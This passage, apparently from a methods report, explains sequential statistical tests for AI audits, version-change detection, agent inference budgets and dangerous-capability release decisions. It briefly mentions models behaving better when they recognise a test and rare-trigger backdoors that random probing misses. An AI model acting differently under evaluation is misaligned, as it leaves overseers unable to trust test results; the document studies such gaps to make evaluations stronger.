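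The other experiment used real results from a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on whether a patient was high priority and 68% on patients' contacts. With q at 83%, 11 of the 28 categories were below the threshold. (Each category is only 3.6% of the data, so a failure mode had to span at least two.)

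Zhou and colleagues ran 40 replicates, each starting with 20 random cases and ending after at most 400. Apart from an auditor told in advance which categories were weak, the same version of the test again had the highest power and needed the fewest cases. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories' scores but learned to sample the weak ones more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. Because the pipeline had failure modes, the experiment measured how quickly the test finds them but could not check its false-positive rate.

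### How a flawed system passes

In the GPQA simulation, audits with fixed strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode. These verdicts were not errors under the definitions above, because the fixed strategies never settled on the failing subgroup. Both nulls were therefore false, and the auditor could correctly reject either one.

Suppose, for example, that a system is right 97% of the time on most inputs but only 30% of the time on a subgroup that makes up 5% of all inputs. An auditor who knows about the subgroup and bets on 60% accuracy will typically fail the system after about six cases. An auditor who samples at random will see about 94% right answers and, with m = 40 and a bet on 95%, will typically pass the system after about 125 cases.

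A pass means that no failure mode exists only if the auditor's strategy is what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent, which means that it eventually settles on subgroups that score below q whenever a failure mode exists. Their Theorem 1 shows that, under this assumption, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit. Many learning strategies meet the condition, including one that samples at random, builds a model of where the system fails and then concentrates on the worst subgroup.

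However, the theorem does not cover m = 40. In 40 random cases, an auditor will see a 5% subgroup twice on average and has a 13% chance of missing it altogether, so there is little data to learn from. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining expert knowledge, which helps when data are scarce, with a learning method that would find the failure eventually. They also suggest a larger m when the risks are high or the failures may be rare.

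Auditors can also measure the strength of an audit directly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends testing it on a positive control, a reference model known to have the problem. If the audit finds the problem in 90% of runs on such a model and wrongly reports it in 5% of runs on a sound one, a clean result is 9.5 times as probable for a sound model as for a flawed one. If it finds the problem only 20% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2, and a clean result is almost no evidence that the model is sound. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests find the problem in them. A control can also overstate the audit's strength if the real target behaves better when it recognises a test.

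Kaur adds that a series of probes counts as one trial, however long it is, if each probe depends on the last. So a hundred clean probes from one adaptive campaign would not establish the 95% upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate that a hundred clean answers to randomly drawn questions would.

When no collection of real inputs exists, the auditor has to write the test cases or generate them with a language model. The guarantees apply to that artificial population. Zhou and colleagues warn that a failure found this way may affect less than 5% of real inputs, and that a pass covers only the kinds of cases the generator produces.

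### Detecting a change between model versions

An audit applies to the version that the auditor tested, but providers can change a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in 29 of 189 commercial model services, which were checked hourly for more than four months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests for any change, but many changes are harmless. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether a particular behaviour has changed by more than a chosen tolerance, ε.

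The auditor gives each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches to tell the two sets of scores apart. Each new pair then multiplies the evidence by

(1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / exp(ε)

The numerator is 1.4 if φ gives 0.2 for the original's score and −0.2 for the current model's, and 0.6 if those values are reversed. When the models behave alike, φ cannot predict which model produced which score, and the evidence does not tend to grow. The distance between the models is the largest average difference that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so the evidence is an e-process. A higher tolerance ε slows detection. Over 100 prompts,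 ε = 0.0038 divides the evidence by about 1.5, and ε = 0.076 by about 2,000.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and saved 10 versions of each along the way. With the tolerance set to zero, up to 2,000 samples, and 48 repetitions per version, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama versions closest to the original. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-positive rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 samples. That check had only 24 repetitions per model, so the main support for the 5% limit is the mathematical guarantee. In a separate translation comparison between Llama 3 and Aya 23, a much better translator, the test almost always found a difference after 100 samples.

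The tolerance is hard to set. Richter and colleagues based it on familiar differences, such as the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. But their distance estimates for two of the altered models were still rising when they had used all the prompts. An auditor who underestimates an acceptable difference will get alarms about changes they meant to allow.

The test also misses changes that appear only in rare circumstances, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge. If a hidden backdoor affects one prompt in 10,000, 4,000 random prompts have a 67% chance of never triggering it. Finding it requires a targeted search like the audits above.

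Richter and colleagues' method needs continued access to the original model, which a provider may have withdrawn. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) instead compare each new observation with a stored sample from before any change, and find that as few as 30 stored examples work well. Their monitor starts a new bet with a full dollar at every observation, rather than dividing one dollar among the starting points, and in its main form it adds up the totals from all the bets. It will eventually raise a false alarm. With an alarm threshold of 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1/α observations, though the guarantee is approximate when the stored sample is small. At α = 5% this is only 20 observations. Someone who checks a model every hour and wants an average of at least 1,000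 hours between false alarms would need to set α at 0.1%.

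## Agent evaluations: stopping an attempt too soon hides capability

The stopping rules so far determine how many trials to run. Because an agent can work on one task for hours, the evaluator also has to decide when to end each attempt. The limit on an attempt is its inference budget, the tokens, time or money that the agent may use. Running more attempts makes the measured success rate more precise, while allowing longer attempts can change the rate itself.

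AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt uses its full budget, 500 million tokens are enough for 250 short attempts or ten long ones. The short attempts would measure the 5% rate to within about 3 percentage points. Ten long attempts with three successes would give a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 65%. The short attempts give a far more precise estimate, but running more of them would not reveal the 30% success rate at 50 million tokens.

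An evaluator who uses a tool such as optstop to run fewer attempts therefore has no reason to shorten the remaining ones. When AISI announced optstop, it repeated its earlier finding that fixed budgets can understate what agents can do. The tokens saved by running fewer attempts may be better used to let each attempt run longer.

### What larger budgets revealed

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores change with the token budget. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier data from two cybersecurity evaluations, bringing the total to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When an agent's history grew too long for the model to read, the software replaced the older part with a summary.

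On the five main benchmarks, agents could submit as many as 999 answers per attempt. In one condition they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. These are the average gains from extending the typical published budget to the largest one tested:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points |
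|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems, so its gain amounts to about 1.4 problems per model.

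The gains in software engineering are small partly because the table starts from a high token budget. TerminalBench sets a different time limit for each task. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens, and the table starts from the upper end of that range. Performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026).

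In all these scores, a task counts as solved if any answer submitted within the budget was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks when agents received no feedback.

The cybersecurity results are the clearest case for large budgets. On a set of 71 separate tasks, the success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. In AISI's March 2026 work with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Irregular limited turns instead of tokens and also found that success kept rising.

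Time limits can also hide capability. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write tasks for training other models. One agent's average score over 24 tasks rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit increased from 45 minutes to 180. The extra time let the agent try its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty, which it could not do by reasoning alone. The short limit had also misrepresented the agent's relative strengths, since its strongest group of tasks changed when it had more time.

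### Why fixed budgets understate newer models more

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, or somewhat more slowly. An agent typically uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that only the newest models can solve. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

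The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI measures a model's time horizon as how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The Decoder reports that horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and every 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

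McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the improvement between generations came from newer models solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, newer models also gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens. There was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but the gain per token has not changed consistently. The evidence that fixed budgets hide more capability in newer models is therefore strongest for long tasks on which an agent can test its work and correct mistakes.

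### An attempt cut off at its budget is unfinished

If an evaluator ends an attempt at 2 million tokens, the result shows only that the agent had not succeeded by then. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The same thing happens in medicine when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because researchers know only that those patients outlived the study. An attempt counts as a failure, rather than as censored, if the agent gives up or submits a wrong final answer.

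Suppose an evaluator has one agent attempt the same task ten times. Before starting, they randomly assign five attempts a limit of 2 million tokens and the other five a limit of 10 million.

| Limit | Results |
|---|---|
| 2 million | One solved at 1 million; four cut off at 2 million |
| 10 million | Solved at 0.5, 4 and 8 million; one gave up at 3 million; one cut off at 10 million |

The naive pass rate is four out of ten, or 40%. It mixes results from the two limits, so it is not the success rate at either. Leaving out the five attempts that were cut off gives four out of five, or 80%, which is too high because it discards attempts that used many tokens without succeeding.

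A success-by-budget curve uses all ten. By 2 million tokens, the agent had solved the task in two attempts, or 20%. Of the eight unsolved attempts, the evaluator cut off four and let four continue. Since chance decided which ones continued, those four can also represent the four that did not, and each counts twice. The success at 4 million therefore adds 20 points, and so does the one at 8 million:

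| Budget | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 10% |
| 1 to 2 million | 20% |
| 4 million | 40% |
| 8 to 10 million | 60% |

This is a version of the Kaplan–Meier method from survival analysis. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves to study when agents end an episode, treating episodes that reach the 20-step limit as censored.

The evaluator must count the attempt in which the agent gave up as one that will never succeed. Treating it as another cut-off would raise the estimate at 10 million tokens to 73%. The curve does not cover budgets above 10 million, where the last unfinished attempt might have succeeded.

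Without any assumption about the four attempts cut off at 2 million, the evaluator could say only that between 40% and 80% of the ten attempts would have succeeded by 10 million. The 60% estimate relies on the random assignment, and the part of it beyond 2 million is based on only four attempts.

### When survival methods are legitimate

These methods require the cut-off to be unrelated to how soon the attempt would have succeeded, after accounting for what the evaluator knew at the start. Random limits meet this condition, and so does using the same limit for every attempt. With a shared limit, the evaluator needs no correction for budgets up to that limit, because the success rate at each budget is the share of attempts solved by that point.

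An operator who ends attempts that look stuck violates the condition. If the four short attempts in the example had been stopped because the agent was going in circles, perhaps none would have succeeded if they had continued, and the rate at 10 million tokens would be 40%. Giving harder tasks lower limits causes a similar error if the evaluator pools all the tasks, because the estimate then uses attempts at easy tasks in place of attempts at hard ones.

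In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) predict, before each task, an upper limit on how many interactions an agent will need to succeed. Their budget is too small to check every prediction, so they choose at random, with a known probability, whether to run an attempt up to its predicted limit. They then weight the results to account for that probability, as the question-bank methods do. They point out that counting every censored attempt as a miss (one that needed more interactions than predicted) makes the predicted limits too high, while ignoring the misses among the censored attempts makes them too low.

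McFadyen and colleagues' software ended an attempt when another language model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. This cut-off depends on how the attempt is going, and an agent that repeats itself is probably less likely to succeed, so an evaluator should not treat these attempts as randomly censored. McFadyen and colleagues counted them as unsolved if no answer had been correct. Some might have succeeded if they had continued, so the curve without this rule could be higher but not lower.

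Evaluators can also use finished long attempts to calculate what a smaller budget would have produced. If an agent solved a task after 3 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns in a 2026 review of capability metrics that this method gives the same results as separate tests at each budget only if the agent behaves the same way whatever budget it expects. An agent that knows it has 2 million tokens may skip some checks and answer sooner, in which case the calculated success rates would be too low at small budgets.

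### Flat results describe one protocol

A success rate that has stopped changing suggests that more attempts under the same conditions would add little, but it does not show what the model could do under other conditions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a joint exercise by government AI institutes. Two agents failed one cybersecurity task in all ten of their attempts. The researchers found that an agent had tried to download a file and failed because of a fault in the test environment, although the file opened in an ordinary web browser.

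Further failures would lower the upper limit on the success rate, but that limit would apply only to an agent working in the faulty environment. A rule that stops when results settle, such as optstop's stabilisation rule, would not detect the fault. In another task, the prompt misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

A curve that levels off as the budget grows can be misleading too. McFadyen and colleagues describe a curve as having flattened if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points in total. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 attempts, so a single late success would add 1.7 points, and a curve counts as flat only if no attempt first succeeded in the second half of the budget. Few attempts could have done so, since only about 5% of those with feedback, or about three per model,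 used the full 10 million tokens.

Whether a curve levels off can depend on the evaluation protocol. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4's curve levelled off within 5 million tokens when the agent received no feedback on whether its answers were correct. With that feedback, the curve was still rising at the limit. Such feedback is realistic when software can check an answer, as with code or formal proofs, but less so for open-ended expert questions.

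HealthBench scores barely changed with larger budgets, but they depended on how the agent used the tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split 10 million tokens across ten separate attempts instead of using them all on one long attempt, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. A user without the scoring key would still have to identify the good answer. On FrontierMath, ten shorter attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget reached 9 million to 10 million tokens. If a task needs a long chain of work, every short attempt may end before the agent can finish it.

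A curve that pools results across tasks can also make long attempts look less promising than they are. Suppose that, for each extra million tokens, an agent has a 50% chance of solving an easy task and a 5% chance of solving a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, it solves 27.5% of all tasks in the first million tokens. In the fifth million, it solves only about 8% of the remaining tasks because most of the easy ones are gone, even though its chance of solving any particular remaining task has not fallen.

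Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a similar result for curves that plot success against how long a task takes a human. A curve that seems to show agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on can come from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help separate the two explanations, but only under further assumptions. One is that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments on two models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared.

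Some flat results do reflect a model that cannot benefit from more tokens. In the joint exercise, one agent reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a difficult set of cybersecurity tasks. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved its success rate, because the agent often repeated the same reasoning. Changing the prompts or removing a single tool also had no significant effect on success in that exercise. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) likewise found that using more tokens does not necessarily improve accuracy on hard problems.

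A high share of cut-off attempts is therefore a reason to test a larger budget, but not proof that it will help. Before concluding that a model has reached its limit, an evaluator can read some failed attempts to look for faults, then run a small sample with more tokens or different tools. If the success rate changes, the old trials are still correct measurements of the old protocol, but the evaluator should not pool them with the new ones.

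### Where a budget should end

Every evaluation has to stop at some point, but some scores keep rising as spending increases. METR notes that evaluators often report the score at a practical plateau, but that this is not well defined if the score never levels off. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that costs can become too high for the AI to be useful. It also distinguishes agents that cost more because they complete larger tasks from agents that cost more relative to a human doing the same work, since a $60 budget may be excessive for a task that takes a human five minutes but small for one that takes a week.

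Irregular proposed choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost should be high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and rise again at larger budgets, where extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI suggests that the budget with the lowest cost per success can help evaluators measure capability without overspending.

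However, the number of tokens used per success can reach its minimum well before the model reaches its limit. Suppose that the success rate of the model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million rises evenly with each doubling of the budget. If every attempt uses its full budget, each success takes an average of 40 million tokens with a 2-million limit, about 37 million with a 3-million limit and 167 million with a 50-million limit. The minimum is at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. That budget is sensible for someone who wants many successes at low cost, but it is too small to show what the model can do.

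Larger budgets can be affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's cybersecurity attempts cost about $10 on average and always under $60. The total cost is high mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a function of budget, so that readers can find the score at the budget they would use and see whether it was still rising at the limit. Brown makes the same proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk. McFadyen and colleagues also examined 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks in their study and found that 42 of the sources gave no token limit.

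A curve applies only to the protocol that produced it, so evaluators also need to report the tools, the feedback and the number of answers allowed. When they compare generations of models, they should use the same protocol and range of budgets for all. It would also help to show how many attempts were still running at each budget, because the right-hand end of a curve may be based on very few attempts.

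AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing, and to forecast high-budget results from attempts with smaller budgets. Until such forecasts are reliable, an evaluator who cannot allow 50 million tokens for every attempt can set that limit for a random subset, as in the ten-attempt example. The evaluator can then use a sequential rule to decide how many long attempts to run, based on the precision needed at the high end of the curve.

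## Dangerous-capability decisions: when the evidence is enough to act

When an evaluation tests for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A false alarm delays a useful model or burdens it with unnecessary safeguards, while a false clearance could help someone kill many people. Because the second mistake is much worse, it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for clearing a model than for restricting it.

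### How unequal costs move the bounds

A developer can account for these consequences by setting the two error rates in Wald's test. Suppose again that an agent succeeds at a class of tasks either 10% of the time, which the developer considers acceptable, or 20% of the time, which it considers dangerous. The developer accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm but only a 0.1% chance of a false clearance. Wald's formulas put the bounds on the log-likelihood ratio at ln(0.999/0.1) = +2.30 for an alarm and ln(0.001/0.9) = −6.80 for clearance. When both error rates were 5%, the bounds were ±2.94.

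Each success still adds 0.693 to the total, and each failure subtracts 0.118. Four successes in a row are now enough for an alarm, while clearance takes at least 58 failures in a row instead of 25.

| True success rate | Average trials | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 0% |
| 5% | 88 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 161 | 10% |
| 14.5% | 192 | 75% |
| 20% | 52 | 99.9% |
| 30% | 18 | over 99.9% |

Except in the first row, these averages ignore overshoot. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 263 trials. On average, the sequential test needs about 80% fewer if the agent is dangerous and 39% fewer if it is acceptable. At a true rate of 14.5%, it raises an alarm three times out of four, compared with half the time for the test with equal error rates.

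A developer may run out of time before the total reaches either bound. Suppose there is time for only 100 trials and the agent succeeds in ten of them. This result is about 39 times as probable if the agent's true success rate is 10% as it is if the rate is 20%, but clearance requires a ratio of 900. If it kept succeeding at the same rate, the agent would need about 185 trials in total to be cleared.

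The developer now has to choose without a verdict. If the two rates seemed equally likely at the start, there is about a 2.5% chance that the agent is dangerous. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a false clearance as a loss of 100, clearing the agent has an expected loss of 2.5 and restricting it has an expected loss of 0.98. The developer should therefore restrict the agent, even though it is probably acceptable. With these losses, clearing it makes sense only when the chance of danger is below about 1%.

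### Claude Opus 4: a risk that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic faced a similar choice in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and make its weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 passed the threshold for these safeguards, but could not rule it out. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 anyway, and released the generally weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the previous standard, ASL-2.

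TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that in internal tests, Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic did not know whether that advice would let a novice make a much more destructive weapon than they could without it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision by saying that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule this out. He described a judgement rather than a calculation with fixed error rates, but Anthropic's position resembled that of the developer with ten successes in 100 trials.

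Anthropic could act before settling whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter standard partly because the safeguards were ready. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company began preparing them while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. The decision was also reversible, since Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that ASL-2 was enough. Anthropic could therefore continue testing after the release, while the safeguards protected against a false clearance.

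The choice of default also affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. If a model stays restricted until the developer can rule out the danger, a developer who wants to remove the restrictions needs a strong enough test to do that. If the model is unrestricted until someone proves the danger, a weak test helps the developer because it is less likely to provide that proof. Under the cautious default, however, some dangers may be too expensive to rule out, and harmless models would then stay restricted indefinitely.

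### Research speed-up: acting on a forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The announcement came in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy counts the pace as doubled when a single year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

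The best public measurements come from an assessment METR had published five days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

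If the interval is read as a rough probability range, there was about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. That isn't enough to conclude that it had, but it is far too high to rule out. The evidence also bears only indirectly on the threshold, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses a baseline without significant help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

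Running more benchmark items would have made each model's score more precise, but it probably would not have settled the matter, because the trend depends on how scores change between models and Anthropic releases only a few models a year. Narrowing the trend estimate would require waiting for more models, and at double the old pace, six months would bring as much progress as a year used to.

Anthropic had also been slow to notice faster progress before. Zinner compares successive versions of the filing and finds that in October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and in the 2 November version it added that this had already happened. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated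 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

Counting expectations lets a developer act in time but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. A false alarm would mean extra security and monitoring, so outsiders may not mind taking Anthropic's word for it. They would have more reason to object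 if Anthropic used an unpublished forecast to declare a threshold *not* met.

Claims of low risk need scrutiny. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing.

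Anthropic has continued to examine the data since the announcement. It did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold by itself, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The decision to treat the threshold as met was the only one Anthropic could make without waiting for more data.

The threshold includes a number for the speed-up, but other parts of the test have no numbers. As Zinner describes the policy, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even more acceleration. These words do not set an error rate, because one reader might call a 10% chance plausible and another might require 40%. To set one, a developer would have to specify the largest acceptable chance of missing a real doubling. A stopping rule would also have to specify when the assessment ends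 and what happens if it is inconclusive.

### Screening in stages

A developer can reduce the cost of testing by starting with a cheap test, such as a benchmark, and running an expensive one, such as a laboratory trial, only on models that the cheap test flags. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The cheap test has the error rates from the earlier example, 10% for false alarms and 0.1% for false clearances. The laboratory trial is wrong 10% of the time in each direction. On average, the numbers are:

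| | Dangerous models | Acceptable models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 990 |
| After the cheap test | 10 | 99 |
| After the laboratory trial | 9 | 10 |

Only 9% of the models flagged by the cheap test are dangerous, because acceptable models are so much more common. The laboratory trial removes most of the false alarms, and the developer has to run it on 109 models instead of 1,000. But the trial also clears one of the ten dangerous models, which the cheap test alone would almost never have done.

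Let a₁ and a₂ be the false-alarm rates of the two tests, and b₁ and b₂ their false-clearance rates. If the errors are independent, the rates for the whole procedure are

false alarms = a₁ × a₂

false clearances = b₁ + (1 − b₁) × b₂

An acceptable model stays restricted only if both tests wrongly flag it, so the false-alarm rate falls to 1%. A dangerous model gets through if either test wrongly clears it, so a strict first test can't make up for a weak second one, and the false-clearance rate rises to 10.1%. To keep that rate at 0.1%, the developer could allow a false-clearance rate of 0.05% at each stage.

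The two tests' errors may not be independent. If both rely on the same poor prompts, for example, both may underestimate the same models. However the errors are related, the false-clearance rate lies between the larger of b₁ and b₂ and their sum, so allowing 0.05% at each stage keeps it at or below 0.1%. But the second test may not reduce the false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flags every acceptable model that the first test wrongly flags, the rate stays at 10%.

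A developer could instead run the laboratory trial on models that the cheap test *cleared*, and restrict any model that either test flags. If the two tests' errors are independent, the false-clearance rate would be 0.1% × 10% = 0.01%. But the false-alarm rate would be 19%, and 891 models would need a laboratory trial.

Screening saves money only while the cheap test can clear some models. In a post for METR (2026), a senior author on a laboratory trial explains that developers could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out risks, because models did worse on them than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. Once models score as well as experts, the benchmark can no longer clear them, and every new model needs the expensive test.

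A laboratory trial is too slow for that, because it can take many weeks and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The post therefore proposes running a trial perhaps every six months and using its results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. This works only if developers can still correct a mistake when the trial ends, for example by adding safeguards to a model they host. They cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

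A computer-based study could serve as a middle stage. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on several biology benchmarks. Such a study needs no laboratory and measures how well people use a model's advice. But if developers use it to clear models, it adds another stage at which they can mistakenly clear a dangerous one.

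### What interim looks could have saved in a trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded.

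Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. They planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, so a fixed sample needed about 75 people per group for 90% power. Reducing the chance of missing such a difference to 0.05%, as in the staged example, would have required about 210 per group. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite, 27% and 12%, were also much too high.

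The paper describes a single comparison of the groups at the end and mentions no planned interim analysis. An analysis after four weeks would probably have found only a handful of successes, because the average times in the paper imply that the nine people who completed the core tasks did so roughly five weeks into the study. Even at the end, when the internet group had five successes, the language-model group would have needed 13 for a significant difference.

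Stopping for futility would not have saved much money either. All the participants started together, so the organisers had already designed the tasks, equipped the laboratory and recruited everyone. According to the METR post, the trial cost $1.9 million and most of that was fixed. Ending it after four weeks would have saved some wages and materials but missed most of the successes.

Interim looks are more useful when participants arrive in batches. If Hong and colleagues had started with half of their participants, they would have expected about 22 of those 76 to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, four or five would have. That total would have shown, without comparing the groups, that the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers could then have changed the tasks or planned a larger trial before recruiting the second half, with little effect on the false-positive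 rate. On the second day, when few people had passed the pipetting test, they did add an easier standard that let participants move on to other tasks.

A larger trial would have taken so long that its last participants would have used very different models from its first. With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, detecting a doubling of the odds of success with 90% power takes about 440 people per group. If each batch were as large as the actual trial, this would take about six batches and nearly a year. Four new frontier models came out during the actual trial's eight weeks. The METR post suggests a "continuous" trial in which new participants join as new models appear. This could track how much the latest models help, but its organisers could not pool all the results as if they came from one model.

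Evaluators can also get results sooner by measuring an earlier step. Half of the language-model group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45 to reach the same proportion. More people in the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A researcher who stopped at that point could reasonably have reported that language models help novices, yet the language-model group was no better at completing the core tasks. Faster progress on early steps might justify precautions while the trial continues, but a lack of progress on them is a poor reason to clear a model, since its help might matter most at a later step.

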